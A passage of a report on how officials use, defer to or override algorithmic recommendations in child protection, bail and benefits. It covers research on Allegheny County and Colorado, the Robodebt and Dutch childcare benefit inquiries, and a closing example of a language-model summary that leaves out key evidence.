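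Input adjustment depends more on the tool. It was common in the accounts from Wisconsin, where caseworkers entered judgements about a child's behaviour and the result determined a payment. In Allegheny, where the software took most of its data from existing records, staff more often experimented with the score to understand it. Workload mattered in both places. Allegheny staff worried about sending caseworkers too many investigations, while Wisconsin caseworkers had to find a bed for a child whatever the algorithm recommended.

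The most widespread explanation is that the algorithm lacks context. Officials gave it in Allegheny, Wisconsin, Douglas County and Norway, about systems that had little else in common. It is often true, since no database records that a father has stopped visiting or that two parents are using the hotline against each other. It also reflects better on the official than any other explanation, and officials can use it to justify a poor decision as easily as a good one. An official can describe in an interview the context that led to an override, but neither the official nor the researcher can tell from that description whether the child was safer as a result.

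## Case records, field trials and experiments: what officials do with recommendations

Call screeners in Allegheny County told interviewers that they based their decisions mainly on the allegation, but some also admitted following scores they thought were wrong. Case records can help show which practice was more common, because they cover thousands of decisions and do not depend on memory. Field trials compare similar cases decided with and without a score. With either method, researchers still have to work out why a decision matched the recommendation.

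### What a low override rate can mean

In each of two hypothetical benefit offices, a computer makes 100 recommendations about whether to pay a claim, and staff override five of them. A researcher also has staff write down, before they see each recommendation, what they would do.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Official's own first decision matched | 95 | 70 |
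| Official's own first decision differed | 5 | 30 |
| Overrides | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of disagreements that ended in an override | 100% | 17% |

Suppose two offices each decide 100 cases with the help of a computer's recommendations. Staff in Office A agree with the computer in 95 cases and keep to their own decision in the other five. Staff in Office B disagree in 30 cases but give way in 25 of them. An ordinary log contains only the recommendation and the final decision, so it would show 95 matches for both offices.

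The fuller table still doesn't show whether staff in Office B were wrong to defer to the computer. Deferring improved their decisions if the computer was right in 20 of the 25 cases, but made them worse if it was right in only five. The researcher therefore needs an independent check on the cases, such as the findings of a later investigation. To detect input adjustment, the researcher would also need a log that keeps earlier answers.

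People may defend a decision more stubbornly once they have written it down. A researcher can avoid this problem by changing the recommendation while keeping the case the same. If decisions then follow the altered recommendation, officials are deferring to it. No county would deliberately show staff a wrong score for a child who might be in danger, but a software fault in Allegheny showed staff wrong scores.

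### The Allegheny glitch

Some time after the Allegheny Family Screening Tool went into use, the county discovered that the software sometimes read facts about a family as zero when the records showed other values. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown to staff with those the model would have given with correct data. It analysed 11,802 referrals in which staff had a choice, leaving out reports that the law required the county to investigate and families with open cases.

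Automation bias can lead officials to miss a danger because the system did not flag it (an error of omission) or to act on a false alarm (an error of commission). In Allegheny, staff avoided many errors of omission. Among referrals with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others.

That difference could have arisen even if staff noticed nothing wrong with the score. A family with a higher correct score usually has a more troubling history, so staff who never looked at the screen would also have investigated it more often. A better test holds the correct score constant and varies the displayed one. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for referrals that should have carried the "mandatory" label, which meant that only a supervisor could approve screening them out. Staff investigated about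 the same share of these referrals whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for risk of removal from home was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all referrals labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. When the displayed score was lower, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones.

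The tool did influence staff. The county investigated about 45 per cent of referrals both before and after the tool's launch, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among those whose correct score was in the mandatory range. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that staff investigated such referrals equally often whatever score they saw. One possible explanation is that the tool led staff to pay more attention to family history in general, even when the score was wrong.

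Staff were also well placed to catch this error. They could see in the county's records the history that the software had read as zero, and they had learned to interpret those records before the tool existed. They have no such mismatch to notice when a score is calculated correctly but is wrong about a particular child. The glitch is therefore good evidence that officials can correct a faulty calculation when they have the underlying data, but weaker evidence that they can correct a faulty prediction.

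In a sequel with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used regression analysis for a more robust comparison. They confirmed that staff overrode most wrong scores appropriately, but found "a slight tendency of automation bias" where screening out needed a supervisor's approval. The interviews suggest that some of this apparent trust in the computer may have been caution about managers, though case records cannot distinguish the two motives.

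An office-wide override rate can also hide differences between workers. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced hotline workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than senior workers' did. If experienced staff leave, the override rate may fall even if nobody's opinion of the tool has changed.

Some judges in Maryland received similarly wrong recommendations because people had made mistakes in working out the sentencing guidelines. Fogliato and colleagues report that, in a 2012 study by Bushway and co-authors, judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. The Allegheny staff, by contrast, mainly resisted scores that were mistakenly low. A call screener who misses a child in danger may face the worst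 consequences of the job, which could explain why so few of them found low scores reassuring.

It is less certain whether decisions improved overall. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), which the county commissioned, found an early gain in accuracy that partly faded. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the share of investigated referrals leading to a new case for services rose from 18 to 21 per cent. But an investigator's decision to open a case may depend on the same family history that raised the score, so that decision is not a fully independent check on the score.

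### Racial disparities with and without discretion

Officials who depart from a score may remove a bias or add one. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny's staff with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically. They concluded that staff had made the gap between Black and white children smaller than it would have been under the tool alone.

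The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, including an identifier that could refer to several children, and sent them a corrected file. The researchers repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The number of children fell from 51,750 to 35,697, but the main result held. The last row of the table below uses the paper's counts of children in the mandatory range to show what a stricter automatic rule would have done.

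| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating every "high" score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" scores | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The county never proposed to investigate every child with a high score, and doing so would have meant investigating 58 per cent of all the children, far more than staff did. Part of the 17.9-point gap therefore depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. Under the stricter rule the gap is 11.7 points, still larger than the gap in the staff's own decisions.

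A more serious objection is to the word "reduce". The gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points afterwards, so staff mostly carried on as before. The disparity they reduced would have existed only if the county had removed their discretion. This is useful evidence against full automation, but it doesn't show that staff corrected biased scores one by one.

Equal rates would not prove that the county was investigating the right children either, and the data on accuracy are fragile. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff, but in the corrected analysis it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. They add that staff were not trying to predict the outcomes the tool predicts, so scoring staff on those outcomes is like judging a player at a game "they are not actually playing".

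### Kentucky's bail presumption

In Kentucky, departures from the score disadvantaged Black defendants. A 2011 law required judges to consult a risk score before setting bail. They also had to presume that defendants with low or moderate scores should be released without paying money, unless they found a reason to decide otherwise. Pennsylvania's later sentencing instrument attached no such consequence to the duty to consult.

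Judges still often departed from the presumption. Megan Stevenson (2018) analysed more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* and found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly. Over time, judges drifted back towards their earlier habits.

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied why the racial gap grew after the law took effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise two causes: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

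The difference between counties can widen the racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose that judges in one county follow 80 per cent of lenient recommendations, and 90 of its 100 defendants are white. In a second county, judges follow 40 per cent, and 50 of the 100 defendants are white. Across both counties, about 66 per cent of white defendants benefit from the recommendation, but only 47 per cent of Black defendants do. Persuading judges in the second county to follow lenient recommendations as often as judges in the first would remove this gap, but training on racial bias would not.

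When the same judges treat similar defendants differently, the pattern looks more like selective adherence. Judges may have accepted a lenient recommendation when it fitted what they already thought of the defendant. But the reason for the unequal results is less certain than the results themselves, because court data do not record what a judge thought before seeing the score, and two defendants who look alike in the data may have made different impressions at the hearing.

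### Field trials in child protection

Researchers running a field trial do not need to interpret each override. If they randomly choose which cases get a score, later differences between cases with and without scores are probably due to the scores, whether or not officials followed them.

*Algorithms and Decision-Making* (Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, 2025) reports the Douglas County trial from which the recorded meetings came. Grimon and Mills, who ran a similar trial in a larger Colorado county, summarise the Douglas County results in *Better Together?* (2025) as slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted the Douglas County trial, which was too small to show whether children were better off. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the trial's researchers, describe its effect as unexpectedly modest.

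The Douglas County design also made long-term effects hard to detect. Because the county randomised access by team and day, a family reported again might come before a team with different access. If each team had an even chance of seeing the score, the probability that at least one team saw it after n reports would be:

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

After three reports this is 87.5 per cent, so few frequently reported families would have had no score at all. Grimon and Mills instead assigned whole households, and each household kept its status for the rest of the trial.

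Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five people could open a score from 1 to 20 for some households and not for others. They did not have to use it, but their notes show that they did so in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could. To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state. They counted six kinds of visit, including injuries, emergencies, substance exposure and confirmed maltreatment, put each count on a common scale and averaged them into an index. They then estimated:

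harm = δ₀ + δ₁ × access + controls + error

Access is 1 if the team could see the score and 0 otherwise, so δ₁ is the average effect of making the score available. The estimate was −0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children whom the county removed from home than for other children. Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to about 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068).

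These results are encouraging but uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the index runs from about −0.10 to almost zero. Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them into an index. A simple count of the relevant visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.100), and the trial found no significant change in later reports or removals. It also found no significant change in the time teams took or the rate at which they investigated, both of which are listed among the trial's primary outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments.

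The score seems to have helped in an even more surprising way. Teams investigated about 30 per cent of referrals with or without it, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score. Someone who checked only whether decisions followed the scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

But the teams seem to have chosen different children. When they had the score, the children they screened out went on to have a lower harm index than those they screened out without it. Because households were randomly assigned, this suggests that teams had become better at recognising which children could safely go without a visit. Among the children they investigated, the share in whom investigators discovered an injury rose from 6 to 11 per cent.

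The teams' notes suggest why the score helped. When it was available, teams wrote more often about siblings and custody, and about what was new or had happened before. The benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals, such as those whose notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the current allegation. They cannot rule out that any reminder of family history would have helped as much, whatever the score was.

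This partly reconciles their results with the Douglas County recordings. Teams there also asked whether a family's trouble was old or new, but only after reaching a decision, which they seldom changed. Teams in the larger county saw the score after hearing the report but before deliberating, so the same conversation could still affect their decision. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two trials also differed in size and in what they measured.

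Two further studies varied access in other ways. Baron and colleagues gave supervisors in Northampton County a score for randomly selected referrals, in a trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, took advantage of a technical limit in a large county in the western United States, where the software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They used about 130,000 observations and calculated the effect as:

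(morning after launch − morning before) − (afternoon after launch − afternoon before)

The subtraction removes any change that affected both sessions, such as a rise in reports. It gives the right answer only if the two sessions would otherwise have changed in the same way, a stronger assumption than a randomised trial needs.

| Setting | Who could see the score | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas County (Fitzpatrick and colleagues) | Some teams, after a first decision | Slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates |
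| Larger Colorado county (Grimon and Mills) | Teams, for some households, before a decision | Same share investigated, but better chosen, and less harm in hospital records |
| Northampton County (Baron and colleagues) | Supervisors, for some referrals | More placements and services at the highest risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment |
| Western US county (Haim and Vaithianathan) | Morning teams | Fewer investigations at low risk, little change at higher risk, and effects that faded |

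The studies differ on which families the score affects. In Northampton County it led to more intervention for children at the highest risk, whereas in the western county it mainly reduced investigations of low-risk families. Northampton's supervisors made different kinds of decisions, including about foster care, and may have had more freedom to act on a high score than teams that first had to find an allegation that met the legal definition. Vaithianathan led the development of several such tools, so hostility to the tools is unlikely to explain the small and fading effects in the western county.

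The studies also disagree about later reports, which fell in Northampton County but did not fall significantly in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial. Later reports are an ambiguous measure because they depend on who is watching the family. In the Colorado trial, reports from the police fell by 12.5 per cent and those from schools rose by 7.6 per cent, though chance could explain either change. Reports may also fall because a child has moved into foster care and no longer lives in the home that people were reporting.

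The evidence on race is similarly uneven. Baron and colleagues found no sign that the score widened disparities. In the control group of the Colorado trial, where teams could not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with such scores. The difference largely disappeared when teams could see the score. But only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups compared had little more than 20 children. Grimon and Mills have also withdrawn an earlier claim that the reduction in health disparities was highly significant, after tracing it to a software error. In Allegheny, Fogliato and colleagues found that the tool left racial disparities unchanged, but a later study that Haim and Vaithianathan cite found that it reduced them.

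*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national data from 2010 to 2023, reaches a much less favourable conclusion. After agencies adopted predictive screening, they did not investigate more reports, but the share in which they confirmed abuse or neglect fell substantially. The paper attributes this to officials short of time accepting the computer's recommendation by default. That could well happen in some agencies, but the data show the results of investigations, not how officials decided to open them. Agencies also choose when to adopt a tool, and may change their procedures or standards of proof at the same time. The trials are better evidence about the places they cover, but they cover only places that agreed to take part.

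### Vignette experiments and what they leave out

In vignette experiments, researchers give participants a short written case and vary its details at random. They can therefore make a recommendation wrong on purpose, which would be unethical at a real hotline.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three such experiments in the Netherlands. Participants had to decide whether to renew a teacher's contract after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. Participants in the second experiment were also more likely to follow advice that fitted a negative stereotype about a minority group,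 whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no special deference to the algorithm, but the researchers found no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair had made discrimination by public authorities a national scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials may be able to learn to avoid selective adherence, at least for a while and in an experiment.

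Their test of automation bias measured only whether people trust a machine more than a person who gives the same advice. Officials who deferred too readily to both would pass, even though they would be ignoring evidence against the machine's output.

For *"Just Like I Thought"*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a prediction system. They varied whether the recommendation agreed with the officers' professional judgement and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own judgement, and explanations made no difference to their trust.

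The first result closely matches the Douglas County recordings. The second seems to conflict with the Dutch intelligence officers' requests for reasons behind the predictions, but an explanation may help people decide what to do next even if it doesn't make them trust the prediction more.

Vignettes leave out several things that mattered in the fieldwork, including legal duties that can conflict with a recommendation. A Colorado team that investigates despite a low score, for example, may simply be obeying the law.

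Participants also have no supervisor. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. In Allegheny and Poland, where staff had to justify a decision only when they disagreed with the recommendation, accountability seems to have increased it. An experiment could test this by giving real caseworkers old cases and asking half of the caseworkers to explain only their overrides and the other half to explain every decision.

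Finally, when an experiment uses invented families, participants' answers affect no real family, and participants cannot find out more about the case. This limits what many of the experiments Green cites can show about Allegheny's call screeners, who could open a family's file and find what the software had missed.

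## Public inquiries: Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Benefit agencies in Australia and the Netherlands demanded money from very large numbers of people who did not owe it, or owed far less. Both countries later held official inquiries, which can order a department to hand over its emails and question officials under oath. Australia's inquiry obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reprints the inquiry's preface and overview. Such records show what officials knew and wrote before they knew the outcome.

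### How averaging produced debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Recipients with jobs had to report their earnings every fortnight, and earnings above a threshold reduced their benefit. The department had long compared these reports with the annual figures that employers gave the tax office. Until 2015, a discrepancy could lead a compliance officer to read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Staff reviewed about 20,000 such files a year.

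Under Robodebt, the department left it to recipients to explain their income. If a recipient did not reply, or only confirmed the annual income figure, the department divided that figure evenly over the period the employer had stated and calculated a debt from the result.

Mia, an invented casual worker, shows what could go wrong. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. From July to December Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse and claims nothing. The work dries up in January, and for the next 13 fortnights she draws the full benefit and correctly reports no income. Her employer tells the tax office only that it paid her $26,000 in the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June. The calculation is then:

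averaged income = 26,000 / 26 = 1,000 a fortnight

benefit due on that income = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 100 a fortnight

alleged debt = 13 × (500 − 100) = $5,200

The department also added a 10 per cent penalty to many debts, which would bring the demand to $5,720. Mia owes nothing, but averaging has created a debt by moving half her wages from months when she claimed no benefit to months when she did.

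Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had a debt of this kind. She had worked full time for half the financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. Few recipients had the steady income on which averaging relies. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the commission, reports on Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over a year. More than 80 per cent of those with varying incomes at times received over $200 a fortnight more or less than their average.

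The department could have foreseen that many people would not correct the figures, because only about 40 per cent made contact in its 2015 pilots. It wrote to old addresses and asked about jobs from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. Some people who replied confirmed the annual total because it was right, but the department had not warned them that it would average that total. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

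### Legal advice that changed nothing

The Social Security Act 1991 based a person's benefit on actual income in each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt unless other evidence showed that the income had been steady. The department therefore lacked a legal basis for most of what it did, and lawyers told officials so several times:

- **November 2014.** In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A note to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.
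- **Early 2017.** After a wave of press reports about false debts, an in-house lawyer advised that the department could use averaging "as a last resort". The advice cited no statute or case.
- **August 2018.** An outside law firm, Clayton Utz, concluded in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Officials never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.
- **September 2019.** The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave the same answer. Within two months the government stopped raising debts from averages alone.

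Tribunal members had also been setting debts aside because averaged income could not prove them. The department corrected those people's cases, did not appeal, and kept using averaging for everyone else. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues in the policy department while they prepared the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in that department, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Wilson had emailed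 her concerns about averaging in January 2015. An official's early objection is therefore poor evidence of how that official will act once the policy is in place.

### What frontline staff noticed and how managers answered

Despite its name, Robodebt began to cause harm before a computer replaced people. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2024), in *Robodebt*, describe an interim stage from July 2015 in which staff applied by hand the approach that the department was building into the online system. Staff handled 100,000 discrepancies this way, but managers had already decided what would count as proof.

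Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, objected to this in early 2016. She wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". In February 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, because she feared others were misleading Campbell about how much had changed. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor's warnings went unheeded. She retired in mid-2017.

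Other staff described similar answers. *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, an article in The QLDR, reported that a former employee named Baker told the commission that whenever staff raised concerns, "we were told the system was working as intended". A compliance officer who testified under the pseudonym Craig Simpson said managers told him that questioning policy was not his role. According to a news report of the hearing, *Robodebt royal commission*, he also said that a spreadsheet in his office ranked officers by the calls they made and the debts they raised. Simpson's is a single account of six months in one office, but Taylor's emails, written at the time, support the wider complaint about how dissent was treated.

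Tenille Collins, a director in the department, had more power than a compliance officer. She testified at the same hearing that in December 2016 she had switched off automatic debts for people who had not replied to their letters. She said that a superior screamed at her for it and that she believed averaging resumed some months later.

Taylor and her colleagues had much of what officials need to catch a bad result. They knew the old procedure, could understand the arithmetic, and sometimes had evidence that no debt existed. But they had no authority to act on what they saw.

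### The Dutch rule of all or nothing

In the Netherlands, the tax administration's benefits office paid parents an advance towards childcare, which covered most of the cost for families on low incomes. Parents had to pay the rest and be able to prove it. For years the office held that a parent who could not prove payment of the full cost had no right to any of the benefit.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers €9,000, and a mother can document payments of only €9,500. Under the strict reading of the law, she must repay the whole €9,000. If the office instead reduces the benefit in proportion to the undocumented €500, which is 5 per cent of the cost, she repays 5 per cent of the benefit, or €450. The highest court for these cases, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, upheld the strict reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law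 left room for a proportionate reduction.

From 2013 the office also used a risk model that learned from past cases. It scored applications for the chance of error, and an official manually checked the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official was not told why the model had picked the case. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that this was discriminatory. Without knowing the reason for a check, an official could not tell whether it was prompted by a problem such as a missing receipt or by the applicant's nationality.

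The best-known group of affected parents, about 300 people, came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating the Eindhoven childminding agency they used, not because the model had selected them. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits office, advised that the office had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers set the advice aside, and it became public only in 2020.

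Two parliamentary inquiries examined the affair. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), published in December 2020, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised officials for treating parents as a group of suspects, lawmakers for passing rules that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding a harsh practice for years. The government resigned in January 2021. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), published in February 2024, covered fraud policy in social security more broadly. It concluded that parliament, government and courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that it could happen again.

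### Five causes, and what carries over

Both scandals are now common examples of the dangers of algorithms, which makes it easy to blame the software for choices that people made before and after it ran.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Required actual fortnightly income, which would have protected people | Required proof of costs and gave officials little express room for hardship |
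| Interpretation | Department treated an average as proof of income | Office and court treated a small gap in proof as loss of the whole benefit |
| Software | Spread a method that staff had already applied by hand | Chose cases for checks, but did not set the size of the debts |
| Targets | Promised savings of $1.7 billion over five years | Government expected the campaign against fraud to pay for itself |
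| Dissent | Managers dismissed staff warnings and left legal advice in draft | Managers set aside an internal lawyer's advice |

In both countries, the way officials interpreted the law did the most direct damage. If Australian officials had followed the statute, the software would have had no averages to turn into debts. If the Dutch office had reduced benefits in proportion, its biased selection of parents would still have been unlawful, but those parents would have faced much smaller bills. Software mattered most for scale, with Robodebt going from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week.

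The targets help to explain why the interpretations persisted. Jacob Priergaard argues in *Not my debt* (2024) that the Australian department had extended its compliance programmes almost every year for about thirty years, because this was one of the few ways it could offer the savings required in the budget process. On that account, an accurate reading of the law threatened savings that the government had already counted.

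Neither case depended on advanced AI. Robodebt's averaging was simple division, and anyone with Mia's payslips could see that the result was wrong. Errors in a complex model's score are seldom so easy to see. The inquiries also don't show how often officials will accept bad advice when they are free to refuse it, because Australian officers were under instruction and Dutch officials were applying a rule that the courts had approved.

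Robodebt does show a limit on what a caseworker's refusal can achieve. The Australian tribunal in effect overrode the department repeatedly, and each time the department corrected the individual case but kept the method. A caseworker's override can also leave the method unchanged if the agency logs it as an exception and nobody checks whether the exceptions have a common cause. The manual stage of Robodebt also shows that putting a person in charge of every file does not ensure independent judgement, because the agency can still tell that person which evidence to disregard.

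### What the people affected could find out

Robodebt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. People who wanted to challenge a debt first had to work out that the department had used averaging, which the commission thought was virtually impossible to do from the department's documents. Amato could do it because the difference between her working months and her student months was so obvious.

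Knowing that a human made the decision may help less than one would expect. Canada sorts visitor visa applications with a system that can automatically approve an applicant's eligibility, but only officers can refuse an application. The government does not tell officers the rules used for sorting, so that the system's analysis will not sway them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the government's published assessment of this system with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

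In the posts, applicants whose refusal letters used standard phrases compared cases to work out what had been missing. One traveller with a four-hour layover had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay and was refused for insufficient funds. Friends could only guess whether the officer had wanted a larger sum or proof of money for the whole journey. The published assessment describes audit trails and an interpretable model, which help auditors but do not tell an applicant which document to add. The posts show people who had a human decision-maker but received no reason they could use. However, the posts are not representative, only about 5 per cent of those collected concerned this type of visa, and they reveal little about whether applicants knew who had decided their case.

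Withholding the sorting rules from officers also has a drawback, as the Dutch case shows, because the referral alone still gives them a hint about the case. A Dutch official knew that a file had been flagged, and a Canadian officer who has to assess eligibility may infer that the system had not classified the case as routine.

### How far to trust an inquiry

Governments order inquiries into disasters. There are probably also programmes in which managers ignored staff complaints that turned out to be mistaken, but no commission investigates those. The two affairs therefore show how warnings can fail to stop a bad policy, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a warning is right.

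Hindsight also distorts the evidence, because once everyone knows that averaging was unlawful, an email calling it risky stands out from the thousands of others in a manager's inbox. The Royal Commission's defence is that it relied heavily on documents from the time. It explained that direct evidence of what happened had been "so lacking", in a passage reproduced on its page on APO, a policy research library. But documents also have gaps, and Clarke and colleagues were struck by how rarely the people who built the software appear in the public record. The evidence is therefore much better on lawyers and executives than on programmers.

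An inquiry can also be wrong. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited that report for two years as proof that Robodebt was sound. Officials had given him a false account of the 2014 advice, but he also chose not to question the legality of averaging in his report. The later inquiries reached different conclusions about some individuals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by four of the six people referred to it, though it applied a narrower legal test than the Royal Commission had.

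### Changes up to 2026

Australia refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies genuinely consult frontline staff when designing programmes, give them a channel for feedback that managers must respond to, and give a written reason whenever they leave legal advice in draft. It also called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published business rules and a body to audit them. Services Australia, the department's successor, records that the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle.

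Discipline followed slowly. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* of its conduct inquiries reports that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times. Only the four still working in the public service received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands to demotions. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that former heads of agencies could face such inquiries. The anti-corruption commission referred neither Withnell nor Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

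The lesson may not have reached other offices. Casey and Maley requested documents from more than 100 agencies for *Robodebt and the limits of learning*. A summary of the research, *How did public service leaders talk to staff about Robodebt?*, reports that almost half of agency heads apparently told their staff nothing about Robodebt in the six months after the commission reported. Priergaard thinks the recommendations fall short because better legal procedures leave the annual demand for savings in place.

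The Dutch parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020, and the government offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. In 2022 the Council of State's judges announced that they would examine more closely whether official decisions are proportionate. Palmen, whose advice the benefits office had set aside, became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents in December 2024.

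Casual work still causes problems in Australian benefit law. *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (High Court of Australia, June 2026) concerned a young man whose weekly payslips from a grocery store did not line up with his benefit fortnights, so officials could not always tell in which fortnight he had earned the money. The court held that, for periods before the law changed in December 2020, officials had to count such income in the fortnight in which they were satisfied he had received it. Unlike averaging, this rule ties each amount to a payment shown on a payslip.

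## Government pilots and registers: systems that summarise, draft and select cases

Most of the evidence about language models in casework comes from the agencies that run them, in pilot evaluations, award entries, press releases and public registers. It is available sooner than evidence from inquiries, which examine a system after it has done harm. Agencies use some systems to summarise files or draft decisions, and others, which need not be language models, to pick out the cases that officials should examine.

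### What a summary can leave out

In an invented case, a care home dismisses Karl, a care assistant, and refers him to the body that can bar people from working with vulnerable adults. Most of the 48-page file concerns an afternoon when Karl shouted at a resident and later apologised. On page 31, a colleague mentions that Karl had twice withheld the resident's evening medicine as a punishment. A photograph on page 44 shows gaps in the medication chart on both dates.

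A language model condenses the file to one page: Karl shouted at a resident, apologised, had no earlier warnings and lost his job. Every point is true and has a correct page reference, but the summary omits the medicine. The caseworker reads this page first and concludes that Karl had one bad afternoon. She checks the references, which are accurate, then skims the rest of the file for anything that contradicts the summary. Page 31, which mentions the medicine, doesn't contradict it, so she passes over that page and closes the case.

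If the software had given Karl a low risk score instead of a summary, she would still have had to read the file to learn what he had done, and a researcher could have used a log to check whether her decision departed from the score. The summary made no recommendation, so she could close the case or send it on without overriding anything. To detect the summary's influence, a researcher would have to compare it with the whole file, or give it to only some caseworkers and see whether their decisions differed from the others'.

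It is also hard to tell from a log of edits whether a caseworker agreed with a draft. If the model writes the letter that closes Karl's case and the caseworker changes two words, she may have agreed with the reasons or only found them well written.

### Summaries of barring referrals

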